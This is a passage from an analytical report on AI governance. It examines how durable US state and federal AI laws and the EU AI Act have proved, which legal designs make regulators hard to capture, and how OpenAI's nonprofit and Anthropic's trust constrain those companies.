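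The FTC proposed its policy statement seven weeks after Colorado repealed its old law, but still used that law as its example (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). A ruling on a repealed law would be hard to get, since courts generally don't decide disputes that no longer matter to the parties. By rewriting its Act, Colorado may have prevented a precedent that could have helped or hurt other states.

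California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and SB 53 left out much of what the industry had opposed most strongly.

New York's RAISE Act, which made its co-author Alex Bores a target of industry election money, was similarly softened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois now has its own law too, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three states' laws as built around transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

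These laws may have survived partly because of those early concessions. A developer that already publishes a safety plan loses little by complying, so it has little reason to spend money seeking repeal.

### Federal ceilings and federal floors

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still regulate how people use them. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), Congress would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois by turning them into national standards. It would simply displace others, such as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan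 AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill itself doesn't distinguish between these two groups of laws.

The draft has attractions for anyone who wants durable rules. It would establish CAISI by statute and authorise $100 million a year for it. (Trahan's office gives the centre's current funding as $15 million, while ABC News gives $10 million.) State attorneys general could enforce the federal standards, so an unwilling federal government could not stop all enforcement. The preemption would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it. Sunset clauses usually threaten a regulatory regime, but this one would give the states their powers back if Congress did nothing.

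Critics thought the draft preempted too much state law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state legislation into a ceiling. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written.

Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the preemption in July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports the sponsors' argument that companies need clear rules and that oversight should focus on the handful of firms building the most advanced models. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers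 for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. California's training-data law would probably survive this version. But the summary mentions no sunset clause, so the narrower preemption might also be permanent.

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce, whom the secretary would appoint, raise the bill's thresholds by regulation, much as the minister could for the invented AI Licensing Authority. The thresholds would still have to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But if an official raised them too far anyway, some developers would no longer have federal duties, while the ban on new state duties would apparently stay in place.

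The plan changed again after the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of the House from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Three other members announced a separate plan the same day in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and neither plan has become law.

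Incident reporting shows how a federal floor would work. California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents, and New York gives them 72 hours. If federal law required a report within a week, New York's deadline would stand and California's would not. It is less obvious whether a yearly audit by any qualified firm is more protective than an audit every two years by a firm the state has chosen. Broadband Breakfast asks who would decide. If a federal official did, a hostile administration could use that power against the states.

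Even so, a federal floor would protect against the misuse of thresholds. States could add their own duties where federal ones had lapsed, and a company that had won over the federal government would still have to deal with the states. The drawback is the patchwork of state rules that supporters of preemption complain about, which is a real problem for a developer that sells the same model everywhere.

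### The EU's postponement

The EU's AI Act is the hardest of these instruments to amend, partly because the Council decides by qualified majority. That normally requires 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. The Commission proposed an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025, and it became law less than eight months later.

| Part of the AI Act | Old starting date | New starting date |
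|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged for the existing bans |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission's main practical reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. These standards translate the Act's general duties into specific tests and procedures, and a company that follows an officially recognised one is legally presumed to comply. Without them, companies would have had to guess what the Act required, and a wrong guess would hurt small firms most. Several member states had also failed to name the authorities that would enforce the rules. The delay therefore looks at least partly like a correction.

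Company employees hold many of the seats on the European committee that drafts the standards, so companies could in principle win a postponement by working slowly, though nobody has shown that they did. The Commission's first version would have increased this risk, because the high-risk rules would have started only once the Commission had confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and Council made those dates fixed. That gave companies the longest delay on offer, but slow drafting can't by itself postpone the rules again.

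A proposal is much easier to stop than an enacted law. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did not need a vote in Parliament or the Council to withdraw the draft.

### Legal form and durability

| Instrument | Legal form | Attack | Outcome by December 2026 |
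|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order (2023) | Executive order | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Gone, though later laws and bills reuse its threshold |
| US AI Safety Institute | Unit of a federal department, with no statute | Commerce changed its mandate and name | Still works, with no permanent head and few public results |
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | State statute | xAI and the Justice Department sued; the legislature delayed and then replaced it | A weaker law based on notices |
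| Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools | State statute | xAI sued, with the Justice Department's support | No ruling reported by late August |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | State statute | Congress considered preemption several times | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | State statute | The governor obtained amendments; Congress considered preemption | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | EU regulation | The Commission, Parliament and Council postponed them | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
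| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU regulation | The Omnibus left their starting date alone | In force |

Eight cases cannot establish how much legal form matters. They cover less than two years, and one president is behind most of the American attacks. Legal form also correlates with political support. Presidents tend to act by executive order when Congress won't pass a law, so their orders start with less support than a statute and might not last even if they were harder to revoke.

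No outsider has yet overturned any of the statutes in the table, although the US federal government tried a moratorium, a defence bill, a litigation task force and a novel theory about deception. The two big retreats came in Colorado and the EU, where lawmakers changed their own rules. Any of three EU institutions could have vetoed the delay, but all three wanted it.

Rules that took effect sooner have tended to survive, and timing fits the record about as well as legal form does. Colorado's Act and the EU's high-risk rules for stand-alone systems each allowed roughly two years between enactment and application, and neither applied as first written. California's law took effect about three months after Newsom signed it. The EU's bans and its duties for general-purpose models had also begun to apply before the Omnibus, and they survived it. A long wait gives opponents time to organise. It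 also means that few companies have yet spent money on compliance, which would give them a reason to want their rivals held to the same rules.

But legislators also tend to allow the longest waits for the rules they expect to be most burdensome, so the burden may explain both the wait and the retreat. Biden's order fits the timing theory poorly, because companies had been subject to its reporting duty for about a year when Trump revoked it.

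## Which legal designs make a regulator hard to capture or disable?

The Trump administration could rename and redirect the US government's AI testing centre because no statute fixed its mandate or its leadership. A legislature can protect a regulator by fixing such things in law. It can limit who may dismiss the regulator's leaders, give it funding that a hostile government can't easily cut, restrict where its staff can work after they leave, and let others enforce the rules if it won't. Most of these designs are much older than AI regulation, so the best evidence comes from the regulation of banks, medicines, factories and privacy.

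### Protection from dismissal

Removal protection lets a government dismiss an official only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. It guards against a government that lacks the votes to change a law and so replaces the people who apply it. The best-known evidence comes from central banks. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. This is a correlation, and countries that dislike inflation may be more likely to choose independent banks.

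A regulator protected from politicians can still be captured by companies. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways, and the commission became the model for later independent agencies. By the 1950s scholars were citing it as an agency that served its industry.

The United States extended removal protection to dozens of agencies. The FTC, for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and its statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had upheld the FTC's protection.

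On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled what was left of the precedent. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that voters can hold the president responsible for how officials use that power only if the president can dismiss them. An agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties, for example by writing binding rules, deciding cases itself or suing in court. The ruling would plainly cover a federal AI regulator that licensed training runs and fined developers.

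The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the court treated the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as an exception. Trump had tried to fire one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over mortgage fraud she allegedly committed before taking office, which she denies. The justices voted five to four to let Cook keep her post while the case continues, because Trump had not given her notice and a chance to respond. They also upheld the Federal Reserve's removal protection, reasoning that it continues a tradition from the early Congresses, which kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of presidential control.

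The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) calls this the only exception so far and suggests that the court may look for similar founding-era precedents in later cases. Finding one for an AI regulator would be difficult.

The rulings leave open whether Congress may still protect ordinary civil servants from dismissal. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the *Slaughter* opinion's exceptionally broad language could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees. For an AI regulator, this could matter more than whether the president can dismiss its commissioners, because a president could disable the regulator by dismissing only the few engineers able to read a test report.

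### What a US regulator can still use

Even if Congress can't choose who stays in an agency, it can still decide how the agency is designed. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists several tools Congress could use. It can require the Senate's consent for more appointments, divide powers among several agencies, and prescribe the procedure for making a rule. It can also set a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members who must be present, or require a supermajority of commissioners for a decision. If the president's party holds three of five seats, a rule requiring four votes means it needs at least one vote from the other party.

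These tools mostly work by stopping an agency from acting, which is also what someone trying to disable it wants. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022, and about 3,800 cases piled up. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes from its six members to act and often deadlocks. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) warns that dismissals could now leave agencies without quorums. A president could stop a five-member commission with a quorum of three from acting by firing three members and nominating no replacements.

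As with the empty seats at the hypothetical AI Licensing Authority, a regulator that can't make decisions restrains developers only if they need permission before they act. A quorum or supermajority rule is therefore better suited to decisions that loosen controls, such as raising a licensing threshold, than to decisions that tighten them.

The *Slaughter* majority noted that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and that Congress may set up independent agencies to help with its own work, such as gathering information. Congress could therefore put an AI testing body alongside its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a fifteen-year term and can't be dismissed by the president. The testing body could test models and publish the results, but not license or fine developers. Developers might refuse to cooperate unless Congress backed the body's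 requests with subpoenas. Still, it would give regulators, courts and voters a source of evidence that neither the president nor the companies control.

States have more freedom than Congress to protect their regulators from the executive, because *Slaughter* concerns the powers of the federal president. Each state's constitution determines how far its legislature can protect state officials from the governor.

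A federal statute should also specify what happens if a court strikes down one of its protections. In earlier cases the Supreme Court removed the invalid clause and left the rest of the statute in force, so the president gained control of powers that Congress had meant for an independent body. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the *Slaughter* majority, asked whether Congress would have delegated so much if it had foreseen this. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026), companies may now challenge past agency actions on similar grounds. An AI statute could provide that the power to change thresholds returns to Congress if a court strikes down the statute's removal protection.

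### Independence in the European Union

EU law often requires the kind of protection from dismissal that *Slaughter* forbids. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), for example, requires privacy regulators to act with "complete independence". National governments may dismiss a regulator's members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job, and must give each regulator its own staff and a separate budget.

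A rule against removing a regulator early can make the removal illegal without reversing it, as happened in Hungary. At the end of 2011, the Hungarian government replaced the data protection commissioner's office with a new authority, which ended the term of the commissioner, András Jóri, more than two years early. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice held that this broke the EU privacy law then in force. The judges reasoned that a supervisor who can lose the post early may start obeying the government to keep it. But the ruling came more than two years after Jóri's removal, and he did not get the job back. A later government would know from the ruling that early dismissal is illegal, but it might reasonably conclude that it could still remove a regulator this way.

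The AI Act is less demanding. It requires national authorities to act "independently, impartially and without bias" and governments to give them enough money, staff and expertise, but it does not specify when a government may dismiss their leaders. The AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. EU treaties require commissioners to be independent of national governments, which gives the Office some protection from those governments, but it has no protection of its own from the Commission, which proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

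### Money and staff

A legislature that votes on a regulator's budget every year can punish it for an unpopular decision, and companies can lobby for the punishment. Permanent funding removes this yearly threat. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. A director hostile to the agency can still request no money, as acting director Mick Mulvaney did. A hostile legislature can still cut the funding, but it has to pass a law to do so, as Congress did in 2025 when it lowered the bureau's limit by almost half.

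A regulator can instead be funded by fees from the companies it regulates, which spares taxpayers the cost but does not always make the regulator independent. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget in fees, but Congress still decides every year how much it may spend.

Fees can also give companies a way to bargain with their regulator. Since 1992 drug makers have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines, and the agency has accepted deadlines that it renegotiates with the industry every five years. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. The deadlines seem to have caused the harm, so the finding does not show that fees by themselves corrupt a regulator. It does suggest that the legislature,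 not the companies, should set the conditions attached to the money.

Staggered terms make a commission's seats fall vacant at different times, so a new government can't replace everyone at once. This works only if commissioners are also protected from removal. FTC commissioners still have staggered terms, but a president who can fire them all doesn't have to wait for their terms to end.

A regulator also needs employees who understand the technology. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US aviation regulator had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) notes that government inspectors had repeatedly reported that the regulator's oversight was underfunded and inadequate. An agency can hire outside experts, but it needs some of its own to tell whether they did the job properly.

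The prospect of a job in industry can make those experts either lenient or strict. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. A 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, by Ed deHaan and colleagues, found mostly the opposite. Lawyers who later left for private firms had been tougher enforcers. This may be because companies want patents from examiners, while law firms want to hire formidable litigators.

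The usual remedy is a waiting period before an official may join a company that the agency regulates. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests that private regulators make employees sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked in the industry off the board, and cap the proportion of employees with industry experience. A public agency could also adopt these limits. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, would let technical staff from AI companies rotate through the groups that respond to dangerous discoveries, but would bar them from cases where they have a conflict of interest. All of these limits shrink an already small pool of recruits.

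### More than one enforcer

When several bodies can enforce a rule, a company gains little from capturing one of them. Congress can let state attorneys general enforce federal AI law, as the June 2026 draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would have done. But enforcers may interpret the same duty differently, and a company may face several investigations of one incident.

Legislatures can go further and let the people harmed sue, so that enforcement doesn't depend on officials alone. Illinois did this in its 2008 law on biometric data, such as scans of faces and fingerprints, and one of the resulting lawsuits led Facebook to pay $650 million. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce, and no attorney general brought a case for thirteen years, until 2022. That case eventually led to an even larger settlement, $1.4 billion, so public enforcement can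 be powerful when officials choose to use it.

Private lawsuits can also make a law less stable. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company could owe damages for every scan, which the restaurant chain White Castle estimated might cost it more than $17 billion. The next year, legislators reduced the damages. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* objects more broadly to lawsuits over harm, because only about half of the money that defendants pay reaches the victims, and because judges and juries without technical knowledge end up setting safety standards through whichever cases happen to arise. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by letting people sue only to enforce a clear duty, such as publishing a safety plan, and limiting the remedy to an order to comply.

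A saving clause states that a new law leaves other laws in force. It can keep a weak new law from displacing stronger ones, but courts may read it narrowly. A US statute on car safety said that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under judge-made law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court still voted five to four to block a lawsuit over a missing airbag, because it would have conflicted with a federal rule that gave manufacturers a choice of safety equipment. A saving clause in an AI statute would be safer if it named the laws it preserved and said that stricter state duties do not conflict with federal ones.

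American courts can also order a regulator to take action that it has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed. In 2004, the Supreme Court limited this power to specific actions that the law requires. A judge could enforce an agency's duty to publish its test results within 30 days, but could do little to enforce a duty to promote safe AI. Even a clear order takes time, and it can't supply the staff to carry it out.

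### A place for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed making capture harder by adding a third party to the relationship between regulator and company, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, would have access to all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with companies, and have the same power to sue or prosecute.

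A company that won over the regulator would also have to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite expected companies to try, so they wanted other groups to be able to compete for the group's role. Members who thought their group had become too friendly with the industry could support a rival.

Some evidence suggests that such groups strengthen enforcement. David Weil found in 1991 that American safety inspectors were more likely to visit unionised factories than comparable non-union ones, inspected them more closely and imposed higher penalties. Union members on the factory floor can see a missing guard on a machine. Nobody outside an AI company has a similar view of a training run, so the right to information would matter most.

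That right is also the most dangerous part of the proposal, because test results can include trade secrets or instructions for building a weapon. A regulator could limit access to a few representatives with security clearance, but it would then choose them itself. Choosing the group is also difficult, because some AI policy organisations get their money from AI companies or their investors, and others have already decided that development should stop. The group adds protection only if it is independent of both the regulator and the companies, just as an extra veto adds little when one party controls every body that holds one.

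### Private regulators with a government licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose a market for regulation. Their scheme would regulate Anthropic, where Clark works. A government would decide the outcomes it wants, such as a low risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It would then license several private regulators that could show they achieve those outcomes. Every developer would have to hire one, but could switch to another that was cheaper or more efficient.

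Under one proposal, elected governments set the goals and private regulators compete to find better ways of meeting them. Its supporters argue that governments can't hire enough engineers or develop new testing methods quickly enough, and that industry standards leave public choices to people nobody elected. They also expect that having several regulators would give the government several sources of information, and that each regulator would have a reason to report a rival that cheated.

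*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adapts this idea into a voluntary scheme. A developer that meets a private regulator's standards and passes its annual audit would be protected from lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct.

Developers may shop for the most lenient regulator, much as American banks did when they could choose between federal supervisors. The Office of Thrift Supervision relied on fees from the institutions it supervised, and one of them, Washington Mutual, supplied more than a tenth of its revenue. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the office's supervision. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, Countrywide had to sell itself to a rival, and Congress abolished the office in 2010. Hadfield and Clark give the example of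 the credit-rating agencies, private companies that misjudged the risk of many investments before the 2008 crisis. The law shielded them from liability for their errors, and no government body formally oversaw them.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposes collective punishment to deter developers from shopping for a lenient regulator. If a private regulator behaves negligently, the government can revoke its licence, and all its clients then lose their legal protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a regulator known for careless clients. However, the threat is least believable when a lenient regulator has most of the industry as clients, which is also when it is most needed. Revoking the licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate to do it.

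How the government pays private regulators could matter as much as how it punishes them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models this with game theory. In the model, each regulator decides whether to invest in good testing, and developers see that decision before choosing whether to take risks. The paper finds that paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch works less well than paying them every time, except when the government discovers that they missed something they should have caught. Good testing makes developers behave safely, so under a bounty a good regulator catches nobody and earns nothing.

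Suppose the government pays a regulator $3 million per developer, and careful testing costs the regulator $1 million more than superficial testing. A careful regulator keeps $2 million. A careless one, whose clients always take risks, keeps $3 million unless the government discovers its failure and withholds the money. If the government discovers half of such failures, the careless regulator earns $1.5 million on average, less than the careful one. If it discovers only a quarter, the careless regulator averages $2.25 million, which is more. In this example, the government has to discover more than a third of the failures to make careful testing more profitable, so it still needs skilled inspectors of its own.

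Bova and colleagues also assume 50 regulators and 50 developers in their model. Hadfield and Clark concede that competition may fail if only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI, which is nearly the case at the frontier.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence than any theoretical model. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random selection of factories. The assigned auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a violation as compliance, and the factories they audited polluted less. Auditors of AI models have much the same incentives, although the danger of a model is harder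 to measure than smoke.

The Gujarat reform removes the feature that Hadfield and Clark value most, the developer's freedom to choose its private regulator. A government could keep some competition by assigning more clients to the private regulators whose results prove most accurate when inspectors recheck them. The regulators would then compete to satisfy the government instead of the developer.

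Hadfield and Clark's scheme is also harder to apply to rare disasters than to everyday harm. A government can revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients' self-driving cars crash too often, but it can't wait for biological attacks to find out which regulator was careless. For such risks, they propose that a group of experts judge whether a private regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. Companies and politicians would then have good reason to influence the experts.

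American legislators have started to adopt parts of the idea. According to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for what supporters call independent verification organisations, Virginia ordered a study of these private bodies in April 2026. In September California's governor signed one law setting up a framework for them and another creating a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The register comes with standards for auditors' independence, according to CIO Dive. Illinois has gone further by requiring audits, though Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession meant to carry them out does not exist yet.

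Independent oversight will be expensive. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) describes an investigation by the nonprofit evaluator METR into a hack of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The investigation used $400,000 worth of AI computing, which OpenAI paid for. An investigator that depends on a developer for computing power can't easily continue once the developer no longer wants to support the work, though this does not mean that METR's findings were biased. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

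### A stronger Licensing Authority

The parliament that created the hypothetical AI Licensing Authority could use these designs to fix its first draft. It is free to protect the commissioners from dismissal because *Slaughter* binds only the United States.

| Weakness in the first draft | New rule | Cost of the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| The minister can quickly fill a majority of seats | Ten-year terms, with one ending every two years; dismissal only for stated causes, after a hearing | A poor commissioner may stay for years |
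| The minister can leave seats empty | Commissioners stay until their successors arrive; a court can order the minister to nominate someone | A minister who likes the current members can delay replacing them |
| The minister can raise the size threshold alone | Parliament must approve any increase in a public vote | The threshold may fall behind the technology |
| Parliament can cut the budget every year | Licence-holders pay a levy under a formula that parliament reviews every five years | The Authority depends on a few large payers |
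| Applicants run their own tests | The Authority assigns outside testers and pays them from the levy | Testers have less reason to cut costs |
| Nobody can challenge a lenient decision | A public-interest group can see the evidence and sue | Lawsuits slow down good decisions as well as bad ones |

The long terms protect the Authority from a minister who favours the companies, but they also protect it from voters. With one seat falling vacant every two years, a government elected for four years would normally fill only two of the five. A party could win an election by promising stricter or looser licensing and never appoint a majority. Chief Justice John Roberts made a version of this objection in *Slaughter*, arguing that voters need to know whom to blame when officials use power badly. He added that agencies independent of the president often become more dependent on Congress.

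British monetary policy offers a partial solution. Since 1997 the government has set the inflation target, and the Bank of England has set the interest rate to meet it. Parliament could decide how much risk the public should accept, and leave the Authority to judge whether a particular model stays within that limit. Voters could change the limit at any election without changing the commissioners. The division would be less clear than in monetary policy, because no single figure measures a model's danger the way the inflation rate measures rising prices. By choosing which tests to run, the commissioners would partly decide which risks matter.

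The levy creates a different conflict because it makes the Authority less dependent on parliament but more dependent on the companies. If four developers paid equal shares and one moved its training runs abroad, the Authority would lose a quarter of its income. Just threatening to leave might give a developer influence over the Authority. A reserve equal to a year's spending would let the commissioners resist the threat, or at least give parliament time to change the formula.

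Rules against hiring from industry would protect the staff's loyalty but reduce their competence. If the Authority refused anyone who had worked for a developer in the past three years, it would turn away many of the people who know how current models work. It could instead hire them, make them sell their shares and keep them off cases involving their former employers. But with only four developers, an engineer who had worked for two of them would be barred from half of the applications.

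Fairness would probably require parliament to give companies the same right to sue as the group, and a developer could then use a lawsuit to delay an order to stop a dangerous training run until the run had finished. Parliament could let such orders take effect immediately and have courts review them within a few weeks. A developer that the Authority had stopped by mistake would then lose those weeks, and perhaps its lead over a competitor.

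## How firmly do AI companies' own safety rules bind them?

Much of what restrains the leading AI developers comes from safety policies they wrote themselves. Unlike a contract, such a policy usually has no other party who can sue if the company breaks it. The company also decides whether a new model has crossed one of the policy's danger thresholds, and can amend the policy if the answer is inconvenient. Its board can make that change in one meeting, without the public process a parliament must go through to repeal a statute.

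Companies have reasons to keep their safety promises, since customers, recruits and governments notice broken ones. Those reasons are weakest when keeping a promise would hurt the business, for example when a rival is about to release a better model. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given some power over the company to people who are supposed to put its mission before its profits.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

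OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, capped investors' returns and put the mission ahead of profit.

The board used its strongest power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Altman was back four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors responsible for the dismissal left (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Nearly all the employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but refusing to reinstate him might have left the nonprofit in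 control of a company with almost no staff.

OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Under pressure from both officials, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge and turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In October 2025 the attorneys general agreed not to object, on these conditions among others:

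- The nonprofit alone appoints the corporation's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's safety committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but may attend all its board meetings.

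The duty to consider only the mission once covered every decision but now covers just those about safety and security. Many decisions are partly about safety and partly commercial, such as whether to shorten a model's tests to launch before a rival.

The two boards also overlap heavily, because the conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the corporation's board. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal was arguably an attempt to do so, though it failed.

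Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit keeps its powers only while it holds a special class of stock, which its own board may decide to give up. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review the change, but has no veto and would have to sue to challenge it. *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* notes that both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court.

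Still, this is much firmer than a company policy, because OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent. The weak point is that the attorney general may be unwilling to enforce it. California's first condition was that OpenAI keep its headquarters in the state, and the memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. An elected official might hesitate to sue a company that could take its headquarters and jobs elsewhere.

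### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a form that allows directors to weigh the public interest but gives them little reason to do so. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents the trust as a way to add the missing accountability and incentives. The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October before selling shares to the public, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the board.

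Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees then in office: Neil "Buddy" Shah, head of a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they look like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees alarmed by a model can advise the directors and, if that fails, replace them, but this may take longer than a release decision allows.

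The trust also lost its working majority for a time without anyone attacking it, because it left a seat empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board had been vacant since May. In early October that left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaking ties.

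The seven co-founders hold the other large block of power through a single, jointly owned share. It carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Lichtenberg reports that the share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

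From the start, Anthropic let a supermajority of stockholders amend its Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent, an arrangement that Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes as a "failsafe". *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* questioned how much independence this left the trustees, and noted that the company and certain long-standing stockholders could enforce the trust agreement. The agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, according to loops, who found that converting the trust's special stock into ordinary shares required the trust's consent.

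Under the 2026 filing, employees other than the founders receive stock that carries votes only on certain matters. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a plan to use such stock as a tie-breaker. Mowshowitz, who read the full filing, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

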